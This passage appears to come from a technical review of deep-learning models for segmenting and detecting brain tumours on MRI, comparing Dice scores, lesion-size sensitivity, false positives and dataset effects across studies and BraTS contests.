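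Ruffle and colleagues do not state whether their formula counts any overlap as a success or only outlines that reach Dice 0.3, but it almost certainly uses the Dice 0.3 rule. They report a log-likelihood of −361 for the formula's fit, where values nearer zero are better. A fitted curve can't do worse than a flat line that gives every scan the average chance of success. If any overlap counted, the average would be about 91.5% and a flat line would score −288, which is better than the curve. Under the Dice 0.3 rule, the average is 76.8% and a flat line would score −537, which is much worse than the curve. The 50% figure for tiny lesions, in contrast, counts any overlap.

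The loose rule may be good enough if the model is used only to flag patients who should have a contrast injection, as its developers propose. The formula is a better guide for anyone who wants to know where the enhancement is. In either case, the volume probably refers to the whole scan, since the study scored each scan once. Ten metastases of 0.1 cm³ would then count as 1 cm³, and the model would look better at finding small metastases than it is.

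### Gliomas from different hospitals

The 76% for glioma before surgery is an average over six datasets with very different results.

| Dataset | Enhancing test scans | Reached Dice 0.3 | Mean Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania | 68 | 100% | 0.82 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 16 | 100% | 0.72 |
| BraTS 2021 | 139 | 96% | 0.77 |
| University of California, San Francisco | 43 | 84% | 0.70 |
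| Erasmus, Netherlands | 75 | 73% | 0.53 |
| NHNN, London | 350 | 62% | 0.42 |

The range is 38 points, twice the gap between meningioma and metastasis. Half of the glioma scans came from NHNN. Without them, the success rate for glioma is 91% (309 of 341), almost the same as for meningioma. The pooled figure alone makes gliomas look about as hard for the model as metastases.

The NHNN scans differ from the public datasets in age, image quality and labelling. Some date from 2006, and the collection includes older, lower-quality images with artefacts. An earlier segmentation model from the same group drafted the NHNN outlines, and one neuroradiologist checked and corrected them, whereas the public datasets came with outlines from other experts. The new model scored lowest on NHNN, even though labels drafted by a related model might be expected to raise its score.

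The collections also differ in tumour type. The Pennsylvania collection contains only glioblastomas, which usually enhance strongly, while the Erasmus and San Francisco collections include other gliomas. Of the 133 enhancing NHNN scans that failed, 62 had less than 0.5 cm³ of enhancing tumour and 71 were in the atypical group. The "before surgery" label may be wrong for some NHNN scans, because patients had up to three or four scans each and the study gives preoperative and postoperative scans of one patient as an example of repeat scans.

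Ruffle and colleagues attribute the spread in scores to differences between sources and between lesions, but their data cannot separate the two. Training on nine datasets and testing on the tenth would have shown how well the model works at an unfamiliar hospital. They decided against this because leaving out the children's or African scans would have made the model worse on those patients. Every score in the table therefore comes from a dataset that also supplied training scans, and scores could be lower at a hospital new to the model.

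### Scans with nothing to find

All 100 meningioma scans and all 70 metastasis scans in the test set enhanced, so the test did not measure how often the model raises false alarms on non-enhancing scans of these tumours. The specificity of 74.4% comes from 117 other scans, which did not enhance: 47 from NHNN, 44 of gliomas after surgery, 11 of children and 15 from the remaining glioma datasets. The model raised false alarms on 30 of these, 25 of them in the NHNN and post-surgery groups.

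Balanced accuracy ranges from 0.739 to 1.000 across the study's subgroups. Where every scan in a subgroup enhanced, balanced accuracy is just sensitivity, and a model that always answered yes would score 1.000. The scores for meningioma and metastasis are therefore not comparable with those for glioma. The lack of a specificity figure matters most for metastases, because people with lung or breast cancer often have clear brain scans.

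### The same comparison with contrast

With a gadolinium injection, the gap between tumour types is much smaller. Bouget, Faanes and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic and Standardized Surgical Reporting for Central Nervous System Tumors*, trained a single network to outline all three tumour types using only post-contrast T1 scans taken before surgery. They divided 7,171 patients from 17 sources into five groups and scored each group with a network that had not trained on it. The mean Dice score was 0.89 for both glioma and meningioma and 0.85 for metastasis. The network's outline overlapped at least part of the tumour in 98% or more of the patients with each type.

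Many of these scans came from the same public collections that the UCL team used. Without contrast, the UCL model's mean Dice score was 0.81 for meningioma and 0.51 for metastasis, a gap of 0.30, compared with 0.04 in the study by Bouget and colleagues. The two studies used different networks and different targets. UCL outlined only the enhancing tissue, while Bouget and colleagues outlined the whole tumour core, including any dead tissue inside the rim, and a solid shape is easier to match than a thin rim. Even so, a difference this large suggests that leaving out the contrast injection lowers Dice scores more for metastases than for meningiomas. A small metastasis is a bright dot after gadolinium. Without it, the model probably has to rely on faint changes and any surrounding swelling.

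Tumour size still affected the network's performance on contrast-enhanced scans. The average Dice score was above 0.90 for tumours larger than 6 cm³, above 0.80 for those larger than 1.5 cm³, and 0.72 for smaller ones. The network missed 94 tumours, 49 of which were smaller than 1 cm³. Metastases, which had the lowest score of the three types, were also the smallest in the BraTS scans, with an average volume of 9 cm³, compared with 21 cm³ for meningiomas and 38 cm³ for gliomas.

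At the hospital in Trondheim, Norway, meningiomas averaged 31 cm³ in patients referred for surgery and 12 cm³ in those followed at outpatient clinics. The outpatient group's mean Dice score, 0.84, was the lowest of any patient group in the study. Doctors who monitor untreated meningiomas are the most likely to want automatic volume measurements, and they would be using the software on the smaller tumours. Size doesn't fully explain the scores, though, because one group of 67 patients with metastases had the smallest average volume, 6 cm³, and scored 0.90.

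Bouget and colleagues had previously trained a separate network for each tumour type. When they moved to one shared network, the Dice score rose from 0.87 to 0.89 for both glioma and meningioma but fell from 0.89 to 0.86 for metastasis. The metastasis figure differs slightly from the 0.85 above because the study reports two sets of results. The metastasis collection had also grown from 396 patients to 1,214, so the newer scans may have been harder to segment. It is still unclear whether a separate network would work better for metastases.

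### After surgery

Scans taken after an operation are harder for software because blood and scarring can enhance or look as though they do, and any remaining tumour is often in small pieces. Bouget and colleagues trained a second network to outline the enhancing tumour left behind. Its mean Dice score was 0.63 with the post-contrast scan alone and 0.70 with all four sequences. Comparing the T1 scans from before and after the contrast injection helps to tell blood from tumour. Some of the gain may also come from differences between the patients, since those who had all four sequences came mostly from BraTS, where scores were higher.

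| Patients scanned after surgery | Average remaining tumour | Mean Dice |
|---|---|---|
| BraTS collection | 15.3 cm³ | 0.80 |
| Trondheim, Norway | 6.4 cm³ | 0.62 |
| Gothenburg, Sweden | 3.7 cm³ | 0.47 |

The scores are lower where less tumour remains. Scan timing also differs, as the two Scandinavian hospitals supplied only scans made soon after surgery, while BraTS includes scans from months later, when the blood has cleared. The cavity left by the operation had a similar average volume in all three groups, 17 to 22 cm³, and the software's scores for it were also similar, at roughly 0.75 to 0.80. That fits the idea that differences in the amount of remaining tumour cause much of the variation between hospitals.

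### The BraTS contests

The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) challenge is a yearly contest in which teams train programs on shared scans and the organisers score them on hidden ones. It began in 2012 with gliomas. In 2023 the organisers added separate contests for meningioma, metastasis, children's tumours and gliomas in patients from sub-Saharan Africa. They also switched to lesion-wise scoring, which gives each lesion its own Dice score and gives zero for missed lesions and for marks where there is no lesion.

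*Analysis of the BraTS 2023 Intracranial Meningioma Segmentation Challenge* (LaBella, Baid and colleagues, 2024) reports on nine teams that trained programs on 1,000 meningioma scans from six American centres and were tested on 283 hidden scans. The winning program's median Dice score for the tumour core was 0.976, close to perfect, but its mean was 0.904, which suggests that it failed badly on a minority of scans. If every other scan had scored 0.976, about 7% of scans would have had to score zero to produce that mean. Hospitals would probably find the frequency of such failures more useful to know than the median.

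| Contest | Part of the tumour | Lesion-wise Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Meningioma, 2023 hidden test | Core | 0.90 |
| Glioma before treatment, leaderboard | Core | 0.87 |
| Meningioma, leaderboard | Core | 0.85 |
| Metastasis, leaderboard | Core | 0.81 |
| Glioma after treatment, 2024 leaderboard | Enhancing tumour | 0.76 |
| Glioma before and after treatment, 2025 hidden test | Core | 0.79 |

Bouget and colleagues collected the leaderboard figures, which are the best scores from teams that could submit repeatedly on the same 70 to 219 validation scans. Metastasis scored 4 points below meningioma, about the same gap as in Bouget and colleagues' own study. The two meningioma results are 5 points apart, so changing the set of scans affected the score as much as changing the tumour type.

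The BraTS-METS challenge on brain metastases began with untreated patients, as described in *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS-METS) Challenge 2023* (Moawad, Janas and colleagues, 2023). *Analysis of the MICCAI Brain Tumor Segmentation* (Maleki, Amiruddin and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2025 edition, which added scans made after treatment. Kundu and colleagues found a large effect of metastasis size in the 2025 data, which is hidden when results are averaged over all metastases.

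The 2025 glioma contest also combined treated and untreated patients. *A Simple yet Effective Framework for Pre-treatment and Post-treatment Glioma Segmentation* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that came second, with results close to the winner's. On the hidden test scans, the entry's lesion-wise Dice scores were 0.788 for enhancing tumour, 0.792 for the tumour core, 0.872 for the whole tumour including swelling, and 0.871 for the surgical cavity.

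Patients who have not had surgery have no cavity, so a network trained on both groups can learn to mark cavities that aren't there or to miss real ones. Qu and colleagues changed the training loss to penalise false cavities without counting the absence of a cavity as an overlap error. On treated patients, this raised the mean lesion-wise Dice score by 0.042 (95% confidence interval 0.028 to 0.057) compared with ordinary training on the same mixture. Their program also uses different networks for treated and untreated patients, so someone has to specify whether each patient has been treated.

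Contest rules can reward practices that would be harmful in a clinic. Because each false mark scores zero, a team can raise its score by deleting the smallest marks its network makes. *On-the-Fly Data Augmentation for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2025), which describes another entry in the 2025 glioma contest, reports significant gains from doing this but advises against it in clinical use because it could remove real lesions. Qu and colleagues deleted only whole-tumour and cavity marks under 50 voxels (about 4.6 mm across). A rule like that does little harm for a glioma, but it would delete many real lesions if applied to metastases.

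### Models built only for meningioma

Models score highest or close to highest on meningiomas in every comparison so far, but these tests rely heavily on the BraTS collection, and results from other hospitals are lower. *Deep Learning for Automated Meningioma Segmentation* describes an nnU-Net model trained on the 1,000 BraTS scans. Its mean Dice score for the tumour core was 0.937 in cross-validation and 0.872 on 310 patients from an outside hospital, where scanning protocols varied and some sequences were missing.

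Part of that drop may come from the reference outlines, because a model can lose Dice points for a correct outline if the reference is poor. Ten radiologists rated the model's outlines and the human reference outlines from 0 to 10 without knowing which was which. They rated the model's outlines 0.32 points higher on the BraTS scans and 1.38 points higher on the outside scans. However, these ratings measure how plausible an outline looks, and radiologists may simply prefer smooth edges.

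*Segmenting with Confidence* reports a median Dice score of 0.92 on 353 outside patients for a group of networks that also calculates a range for the tumour's volume. The best version's range contained the true volume in 92.8% of cases. Such a range would help a doctor decide whether a meningioma has really grown between two scans. A median Dice score can be well above the mean, as in the BraTS winner's results.

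The lowest scores come from Auckland, where Shen, Jun and colleagues (2026) used 817 post-contrast scans from 282 hospital patients in *Evaluating SegResNet for single-modality meningioma segmentation on T1 contrast-enhanced MRI*. A network trained only on local scans reached a mean Dice score of 0.757. Adding 200 BraTS scans to the training set raised the score to 0.779, but adding 400 gave 0.767, and training on BraTS first and then adjusting to the Auckland scans gave 0.759. These differences are small and follow no clear pattern, so they could be due to chance.

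Image preparation had a larger effect. Software usually strips the skull and face from a brain scan before analysis, partly to protect the patient's identity. Meningiomas grow against the skull and sometimes through it, so this step can remove part of the tumour. On Auckland scans without this damage, the Dice score was as high as 0.840. In the BraTS data, LaBella and colleagues found that the marked tumour or swelling touched the cut edge in 1,286 of 1,424 cases (90%). The nnU-Net model failed most often on tumours at the base of the skull or within the bone.

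This weakness is specific to meningioma and has little to do with size. Gliomas and metastases mostly lie inside the brain, so skull stripping rarely removes them. A hospital choosing software for meningioma should therefore check how the program removes the skull from scans, and test it on skull-base tumours in particular.

Mean Dice scores for meningioma range from 0.76 to 0.94 across these tests. This spread is more than four times the gap between tumour types that Bouget and colleagues found on scans with contrast. As with the glioma datasets, the source of the scans can affect the score more than the tumour type does.

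### Differences between patients with the same tumour type

*Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 publicly available segmentation models, entered in BraTS contests between 2018 and 2023, on 648 glioma patients from the San Francisco and Pennsylvania collections. In a statistical analysis, differences between patients accounted for 31% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the score and the part of the tumour, and differences between models for only 4% to 22%. Cases that were hard for one model therefore tended to be hard for the others.

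Tumour type and grade predicted some of the variation in accuracy. With other factors held fixed, the Dice score for enhancing tumour was about 1.05 standard deviations lower in other gliomas than in glioblastoma, and 1.27 higher in grade 4 tumours than in grade 2. (Grades run from 1 to 4, with 4 the most aggressive.) Together, these effects give an expected difference of about 2.3 standard deviations between a glioblastoma and a grade 2 glioma. Many grade 2 tumours have hardly any enhancing tissue, so the programs have very little to outline.

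Dice scores were also 0.33 to 0.77 standard deviations lower for patients who had only a biopsy than for patients whose surgeons removed all the visible tumour. The San Francisco scans were made before surgery, so the operation cannot have caused the difference there. Surgeons tend to choose biopsy when a tumour is deep or spread out, and those features may make it hard to outline. Whole-tumour scores were slightly higher for men than for women, by 0.13 standard deviations, and age had no clear effect.

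Together, the recorded clinical factors explained only 2% to 28% of the variation, so most of what made a patient's scan difficult was something else, such as the tumour's size or the image quality. Newer programs tended to be more accurate and more consistent across patients. The three 2023 entries and the 2021 winner took the top four places however the ranking weighted accuracy and consistency. But parts of both collections had been released with BraTS 2021, so those four programs may have trained on some of the patients used to test them.

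## Tests of metastasis detection by lesion size and number

Metastases provide the most evidence on how size and number affect detection, because one patient can have dozens of lesions, from tiny spots to masses several centimetres across. Most researchers test the software on its own, using stored scans of patients already diagnosed with metastases.

### Pooled results

*Deep Learning for Detecting Brain Metastases on MRI*, a meta-analysis from January 2023, combined 24 studies. The pooled sensitivity was 89% (95% confidence interval 84–92%), but individual studies ranged from 58% to 98%. Among the 18 studies that counted by lesion, I², the share of the variation between studies that chance does not explain, was 97%, so the average is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect. The average is probably also a little optimistic, because the reviewers used each study's internal test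 results and took the best algorithm where a study tried several.

Newer estimates are slightly lower. *Brain metastasis tumor segmentation and detection using deep learning algorithms* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) pooled 42 studies and found a sensitivity of 87% by lesion and 86% by patient. *Artificial Intelligence Detection and Segmentation Models* (Wang, Shiao and colleagues, 2024) included only studies that tested software on patients from another hospital or a later period. Nineteen studies qualified, ten of them on metastases, and the pooled sensitivity was 86% by lesion and 87% by patient. The three estimates are close, but the reviews share many studies, and none of their searches went past July 2023.

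### Why the studies disagree

Slice thickness is one cause, and it ranged from 0.43 to 7.22 mm in the studies the 2023 reviewers collected. A metastasis 3 mm across fills at most 60% of the depth of a 5 mm slice, so its brightness blends with that of the normal brain around it, and it may show on only one image. On 1 mm slices, the same lesion shows on about three images, at full brightness on the middle one. Wang, Hsu and colleagues found that slice thickness significantly affected per-lesion sensitivity.

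Detection of small metastases also depends on the type of image. Blood vessels brighten after a gadolinium injection, and in cross-section a vessel can look like a small metastasis. Black-blood imaging suppresses the signal from the vessels and leaves the metastases bright. In a study by Park and colleagues that the 2023 meta-analysis describes, software found 23.5% of metastases under 3 mm on ordinary post-contrast images and 82.4% on black-blood images. Software using both types of image found no more of these lesions than software using black-blood images alone, but it produced fewer false positives.

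Researchers also differ in which lesions and patients they include. *Extended nnU-Net for Brain Metastasis Detection and Segmentation*, a study of 2,092 patients from seven institutions, includes only metastases of 2 mm or more. Six of the studies in the 2023 meta-analysis excluded patients because of the size or number of their lesions.

Such a cut-off can have a large effect. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of deep learning‐based methods for automatic detection and segmentation*, trained eight models on public scans and tested them on 372 other patients with 2,302 metastases. The best model found 79.6% of the lesions, with 2.46 false positives per patient, but only 50.5% of the 469 lesions under 3 mm. Excluding those lesions from the count would raise its sensitivity to 87%, about the same as the pooled estimates.

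The number of false positives accepted also varies between studies. In *2.5D and 3D segmentation of brain metastases with deep learning*, Ottesen, Yi and colleagues (2023) trained three networks on scans from Stanford University, then tested them on 51 other Stanford patients and 65 patients in Oslo. The 2.5D network processes five neighbouring slices at a time, while the 3D network and nnU-Net process blocks of the brain.

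| Network | Stanford: lesions found | Stanford: false positives per patient | Oslo: lesions found | Oslo: false positives per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5D | 79% | 6.2 | 88% | 1.0 |
| 3D | 71% | 3.2 | 86% | 0.4 |
| nnU-Net | 65% | 1.7 | 78% | 0.1 |

At both hospitals, the network that found the most lesions also produced the most false positives. All three networks did better in Oslo, although none had been trained on scans from there. The mix of patients may be the reason, since 54 of the 65 Oslo patients had three metastases or fewer.

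The 2023 reviewers could not pool false positives because some studies counted them per patient and others per scan, slice or lesion. Even a rate per patient can be unclear. *Deep learning-based metastasis detection in patients with lung cancer* reports 2.09 false positives per patient at one hospital and 0.77 at another. The first figure is 258 false positives divided by 123 patients. But the paper also reports 2,078 lesions at that hospital and an average of 8.7 per patient, which would mean about 239 patients and a rate of about 1.1.

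Experts disagree about which spots are metastases. In *Automatic longitudinal assessment of brain metastases improves detection of disease progression* (Weiss, Bousabarah and colleagues, 2026), two neuroradiologists at Yale read the same scans without AI. Of 353 true lesions, one reader alone found 59 and the other alone found 15, so they disagreed on 74, or 21%. Twelve of these later grew enough to count as progressing disease. A program's score can therefore depend on whose reading the researchers treat as correct.

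### The Stanford test of VBrain

VBrain, a commercial program from Vysioneer, helps doctors outline brain tumours for radiation treatment. It combines a network for tumours in general with another for small lesions, and reads a CT scan along with the post-contrast MRI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in 2021.

Wang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified assessment of an FDA-cleared deep learning algorithm for automated detection*, tested VBrain on 100 randomly chosen Stanford patients who had radiosurgery between 2017 and 2020 and no earlier brain surgery or brain radiation. They compared the program's outlines with the ones doctors had drawn for treatment, and counted a lesion as found if the two overlapped. Some of the researchers work for Vysioneer.

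| Lesion diameter | Lesions found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm or more | 107 of 108 | 99% |
| 7.5 to 10 mm | 55 of 58 | 95% |
| 5 to 7.5 mm | 93 of 99 | 94% |
| Under 5 mm (calculated) | 129 of 165 | 78% |
| All | 384 of 430 | 89% |

The Stanford paper gives percentages without counts, and no figure for lesions under 5 mm. The counts in the table are reconstructed from those percentages, and the 78% is calculated from the counts. Overall, 384 of 430 lesions were found, including 255 of the 265 that measured 5 mm or more, which leaves 129 of 165 smaller lesions.

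Wang, Qu and colleagues report 435 lesions in total, but their overall sensitivity of 89.30% matches 384 detected out of 430, and no whole number out of 435 gives that figure. If the five unexplained lesions were all under 5 mm, sensitivity in that group would be between 76% and 79%, so the discrepancy makes little difference. Chance adds more uncertainty, since the 95% interval around the group's 78% sensitivity runs from about 71% to 84%, and it would be wider if misses cluster in certain patients.

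By this reconstruction, VBrain missed 46 lesions, 36 of them under 5 mm. The paper's conclusion highlights the 96% sensitivity for lesions of 5 mm or more, but 38% of the lesions in the test were smaller than that. A strict overlap threshold cannot explain the lower sensitivity for these smaller lesions, because the test counted any overlap as a detection.

The reference outlines came from treatment plans. If the doctors had overlooked a lesion, VBrain's failure to mark it would not count as a miss, and a correct mark on it would count as a false positive. VBrain averaged 0.72 false positives per patient by this standard. Its sensitivity for all the small metastases on these scans, including any the doctors missed, is unknown.

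As expected from the geometry, Dice scores rose with lesion size, but the average distance between the program's edge and the doctors' edge, about 0.7 mm, was not significantly related to size. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern. Their three leading models had Dice scores of about 0.4 for lesions under 3 mm and above 0.75 for lesions over 12 mm, but the share of the surface within 1 mm of the reference stayed above 0.85 at all sizes.

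The Stanford team found no significant differences in performance by sex, age, race or type of primary cancer, but some of these groups were too small for a useful test. Only three patients were Black and only two had sarcoma.

### Lesions under 3 mm

Sensitivity falls further among lesions smaller than 5 mm. Xu and colleagues and the 2023 meta-analysis cite sensitivities for smaller size groups from earlier detectors by Rudie, Zhou, Ziyaee and their colleagues. *A Data-Centric Approach to Deep Learning for Brain Metastasis Analysis at MRI* (Topff, Petrychenko and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result for the smallest lesions.

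| Detector | Under 3 mm | 3 to 6 mm | Over 6 mm | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudie and colleagues | 15% | 77% | not given | not given |
| Zhou and colleagues | 25% | 87% | 99% | 85% |
| Xu and colleagues, best model | 51% | 80% | 94% | 80% |
| Ziyaee and colleagues | 68% | 70% | 96% | 85% |
| Topff and colleagues | 93% | not given | not given | 97% |

Zhou and colleagues' detector and Ziyaee and colleagues' detector both have an overall sensitivity of 85%, but one found 25% of the smallest lesions and the other found 68%. A hospital could not see this difference from the overall figure alone. The comparison is rough because each team used its own patients and scans.

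In their external test, Topff and colleagues found 196 of 210 metastases under 3 mm and 739 of 750 larger ones, with an average of 0.6 false positives per patient. This is the strongest evidence that software can detect tiny lesions well. Their network was a modified nnU-Net. Xu and colleagues trained a standard nnU-Net that found only 47% of lesions under 3 mm, so the basic design probably doesn't explain Topff and colleagues' better result.

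The quality of the training data may affect how well software detects metastases. Topff and colleagues trained on 1,451 scans from 30 scanners, and radiologists repeatedly reviewed the tumour outlines, with systematic quality checks. In UCSF's *Building Deployable Brain Metastasis with AI*, Topff says that people in the field see better data as the more important route to software that doctors can trust. Xu and colleagues trained on public scans and suggest that the scans' lower resolution weakened their models on small tumours. But careful outlines can also raise a test score without improving the software, because they remove errors from the test reference as well as from the training data.

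Yin and colleagues, whom the 2023 meta-analysis also cites, reported that their software found 89% of metastases under 3 mm. Their dataset had 11,514 metastases, 58.6% of them under 5 mm. Detection was also high in the lung cancer study, where 82% and 76% of the metastases at the two hospitals were under 5 mm and the software found 91% and 88% of all lesions. Even if every missed lesion was under 5 mm, the software would still have found about 89% of these small lesions at one hospital and 85% at the other, compared with the 78% calculated for VBrain.

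People are also more likely to miss small lesions than large ones. In *Deep learning-based image enhancement for improved black blood imaging in brain metastasis*, two readers working on standard images found an average of 69% of metastases under 5 mm, 85% of those from 5 to 10 mm and 89% of larger ones. One reader found 81% of the smallest group and the other 56%. In Rudie and colleagues' study, radiologists found 63% of lesions under 3 mm and the software found 15%, so the software missed many lesions that people could see.

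### Few lesions and many

VBrain's per-lesion sensitivity was 85% in patients with one or two metastases (70 of 82) and 90% in patients with three or more (314 of 348). Wang, Qu and colleagues report a significant association between sensitivity and lesion count (p = 0.03), but the data don't show that having more lesions makes each one easier to find.

The gap is about 5 points, with a standard error of 4.2 points even if every lesion is independent, so the p-value is 0.25. The published p-value comes from a different test, which ranks patients by their individual sensitivities. That test can give a significant result even when the program is equally good at finding every lesion. A program that finds 90% of lesions would have a perfect score in 90% of patients with one lesion but in only 35% of patients with ten. The ranks differ because a patient with one lesion can score only 0% or 100%.

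Differences in lesion size could also explain the gap in sensitivity. Suppose VBrain finds 78% of lesions under 5 mm and 96% of larger ones, however many the patient has. If 60% of lesions were under 5 mm in patients with one or two metastases, and a third were in the other patients, its sensitivity would be 85% in the first group and 90% in the second. Those proportions would fit the total of 165 small lesions. The paper does not give lesion sizes for each group, so readers cannot check whether this happened. If the patients with more metastases had smaller ones instead, adjusting for size would widen the gap.

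One patient had 52 metastases, 15% of all the lesions in the group with three or more. The program found 90% of this patient's metastases, so removing the patient would leave the group's sensitivity almost unchanged. But lesions from one patient are weaker evidence than the same number from different people.

A smaller study points the other way. *Deep-Learning-Based Automatic Detection and Segmentation of Brain Metastases with Small Volume* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested a network on 12 patients with 58 metastases. The network found every lesion in the nine patients with fewer than ten, and 93.5% in the three patients with ten or more, where it missed two. If the misses were random, both would have fallen in the patients with ten or more about 28% of the time. Both missed lesions were also smaller than 0.04 cm³, or about 4 mm across, so size explains the misses at least as well as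 number does.

The most extreme case is a Stanford patient with 153 metastases in the test by Ottesen and colleagues. The 2.5D network found 56 of them, or 37%. Without this patient, one of 51, the network's sensitivity on the Stanford scans would rise from 79% to 88%. A patient with so many lesions may have unusually small ones, and none of these three tests adjusts for size and number together.

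### Results counted by patient

Researchers define per-patient sensitivity in at least three ways. Some count a patient as detected if the software finds at least one of their lesions, some only if it finds all of them, and some calculate sensitivity for each patient and average the results.

Xu and colleagues use two of these definitions of patient-level sensitivity in one paper. In the abstract, it is the share of patients with at least one lesion detected, but in the methods section, a patient counts as a failure if the model missed any lesion. They report high patient-level sensitivity for all eight models, almost certainly using the first definition, because part of their test set averaged about 14 lesions per patient. If misses were independent, a model that finds 80% of lesions would find all 14 in only about 4% of such patients.

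On the Stanford scans, Ottesen and colleagues' 2.5D network had a sensitivity of 0.88 when averaged across patients and 0.79 when calculated across all lesions. Most of that difference comes from one patient with 153 metastases.

The pooled patient-wise sensitivity of 89% in the 2023 meta-analysis is mainly an average of lesion sensitivities weighted by the number of patients. The reviewers multiplied each study's reported sensitivity by its number of patients, although 20 of the 24 studies had measured sensitivity by lesion. The figure therefore does not mean that software recognises 89% of patients with metastases.

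Few studies measure how often software marks a lesion in someone who has none. Yoo and colleagues could not calculate specificity because every patient in their test set had at least one metastasis. Topff and colleagues, however, collected 1,985 scans, 35% of them from cancer patients without brain metastases.

### Tiny lesions and false alarms

*Scale-Aware 3D Deep Learning for Robust Brain Metastasis Detection in Multimodal MRI* (September 2026) tests a detector on 97 patients from the BraTS collection, who had 667 lesions in total. The detector averages the output of two networks, one that views blocks of the brain 96 mm wide and one that views blocks 64 mm wide. The wider blocks give more context, while a small lesion fills more of a narrower block.

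| Lesion volume | Diameter of a sphere | Lesions found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.010 cm³ | under 2.7 mm | 4 of 70 | 6% |
| 0.010–0.025 cm³ | 2.7–3.6 mm | 31 of 95 | 33% |
| 0.025–0.050 cm³ | 3.6–4.6 mm | 36 of 87 | 41% |
| 0.050–0.100 cm³ | 4.6–5.8 mm | 49 of 84 | 58% |
| 0.100–0.500 cm³ | 5.8–9.8 mm | 97 of 139 | 70% |
| 0.500 cm³ or more | 9.8 mm or more | 171 of 192 | 89% |

These results are for a detector that discards any mark smaller than 0.010 cm³. It still found four lesions below that size because it outlined them as larger than they were. Removing the filter raised sensitivity from 6% to 17% for the smallest lesions and from 58% to 62% overall, but it also raised false positives from 2.64 to 6.32 per patient. Across the 97 patients, that is about 25 more metastases found and 357 more false marks, so a radiologist would have to dismiss about 14 false marks for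 each extra metastasis. A stricter filter, at 0.050 cm³, cut false positives to 1.10 per patient but lowered the combined score for sensitivity and precision.

Showing the network small lesions more often during training did not improve this trade-off. At about 4 false positives per patient, sensitivity was 54% with ordinary sampling and 50% with extra small lesions. Bousabarah and colleagues, cited in the 2023 meta-analysis, trained a model only on metastases under 0.4 cm³. Its sensitivity for small metastases was 62–68%, compared with 40–51% for their other models, but it found only 43–53% of metastases of all sizes.

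The scale-aware detector's results may be too favourable, because its developers chose the threshold and filter on the same 97 patients they used to test it. Its score for finding lesions was 0.592 on those patients but 0.385 on 179 official BraTS validation cases. However, because of a file error, the submitted version used one network twice instead of two different ones, so the lower score was not a fair test of the combined design.

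Other changes to training can reduce false alarms without missing more lesions. In *Effect of Anatomic Contextual Information on the Performance*, Truong, Houri and colleagues (2026) trained two nnU-Nets on the same 301 scans. One was trained to outline only metastases, and the other was also trained to outline the brainstem, the eyeballs and lenses, and the optic nerves and their crossing point. On 100 test scans with 421 metastases, the network trained on normal anatomy placed 151 false marks, compared with 231 for the other. The median share of marks that were real metastases rose from 50% to 77%. Sensitivity also improved slightly, but the size mix of the missed lesions did not change significantly, so there is no sign that the method helps especially with tiny lesions.

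Truong and colleagues then checked each false mark against the patient's other scans and medical history.

| What the network had marked | Trained on metastases only | Trained on metastases and normal anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Real tumour, confirmed by other scans or history | 22 | 47 |
| Possible tumour, with no other scans to confirm it | 2 | 21 |
| Brain tissue with no visible cause | 125 | 31 |
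| Spot outside the brain with no lesion | 49 | 21 |
| Blood vessel | 17 | 13 |
| Skull | 16 | 18 |
| Total | 231 | 151 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer unexplained marks in normal brain tissue. The number of marks on blood vessels barely changed, perhaps because the network learned to outline other structures but not vessels.

Some of the confirmed tumours were very small lesions that doctors had not outlined when planning radiosurgery, and others had received whole-brain radiation earlier. A false-positive count based on treatment plans therefore overstates the software's errors, and in this test it also understated the benefit of teaching the network anatomy. With the confirmed and possible tumours excluded, false marks fell from 207 to 83 (2.1 to 0.8 per scan).

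## Tests of whether AI can name the tumour type

Once a scan has shown a tumour, the patient's next steps depend on its type. If doctors suspect a metastasis, they look for the original cancer elsewhere in the body. If they suspect a glioma, they usually refer the patient straight to a neurosurgeon. A pathologist confirms the type by examining tissue from surgery or a biopsy, so researchers prefer to judge software against that diagnosis.

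Requiring tissue also changes which patients enter a test. *Accuracy of Intra-Axial Brain Tumor Characterization in the Emergency MRI Reports* (Sirén, Turkia and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 patients at a Finnish hospital whose emergency MRI showed a suspected new tumour within the brain tissue, a group that excludes typical meningiomas. Doctors had brain tissue for 108 of them. Based on the published percentages, these included 77 of the 81 patients with glioma but only 16 of the 52 with metastasis. A sample from the original cancer often makes brain surgery unnecessary, so a test limited to cases confirmed by brain tissue leaves out many straightforward metastases.

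### Why a glioblastoma can look like a metastasis

Glioblastomas and metastases can both outgrow their blood supply, so the centre dies and leaves an enhancing ring around a dark core, with swelling outside it. The most useful difference is in the swelling, which contains tumour cells as well as fluid around a glioblastoma but is mostly fluid around a metastasis. Ordinary MRI often cannot distinguish the two kinds of swelling.

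Sirén and colleagues describe a patient whose scan had been clear six months earlier and now showed a ring-shaped tumour with a lot of swelling. The radiologist suggested a single metastasis, and the patient had a CT scan of the chest and abdomen to look for the original cancer. There was none, and the tumour was a glioblastoma, which starts in the brain. Another patient had brain surgery for a presumed glioma that turned out to be Baló concentric sclerosis, a rare inflammatory disease that surgery does not help. Software that can answer only "glioblastoma" or "metastasis" would have been wrong about that patient.

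### What the number of lesions reveals

Radiologists treat several lesions as a sign of metastasis and a single lesion as a sign of glioma. The table, calculated from the Finnish paper's counts, shows how reliable these signs are. The counts disagree by one on how many reports were wrong, so each number in the table could be off by one.

| | Metastasis | Glioma |
|---|---|---|
| Several lesions | 21 | 6 |
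| One lesion | 31 | 75 |

About 40% of patients with metastasis had several lesions, compared with 7% of patients with glioma. Several lesions therefore multiply the odds of metastasis rather than glioma by about five. A single lesion lowers those odds by only about a third, because 60% of patients with metastasis also had just one.

A program that labelled every patient with several lesions as having metastases and every patient with one lesion as having a glioma would be right for 96 of these 133 patients (72%), but it would mislabel 31 of the 52 metastasis cases as gliomas. A network could learn something close to this rule if most training scans with several lesions showed metastases.

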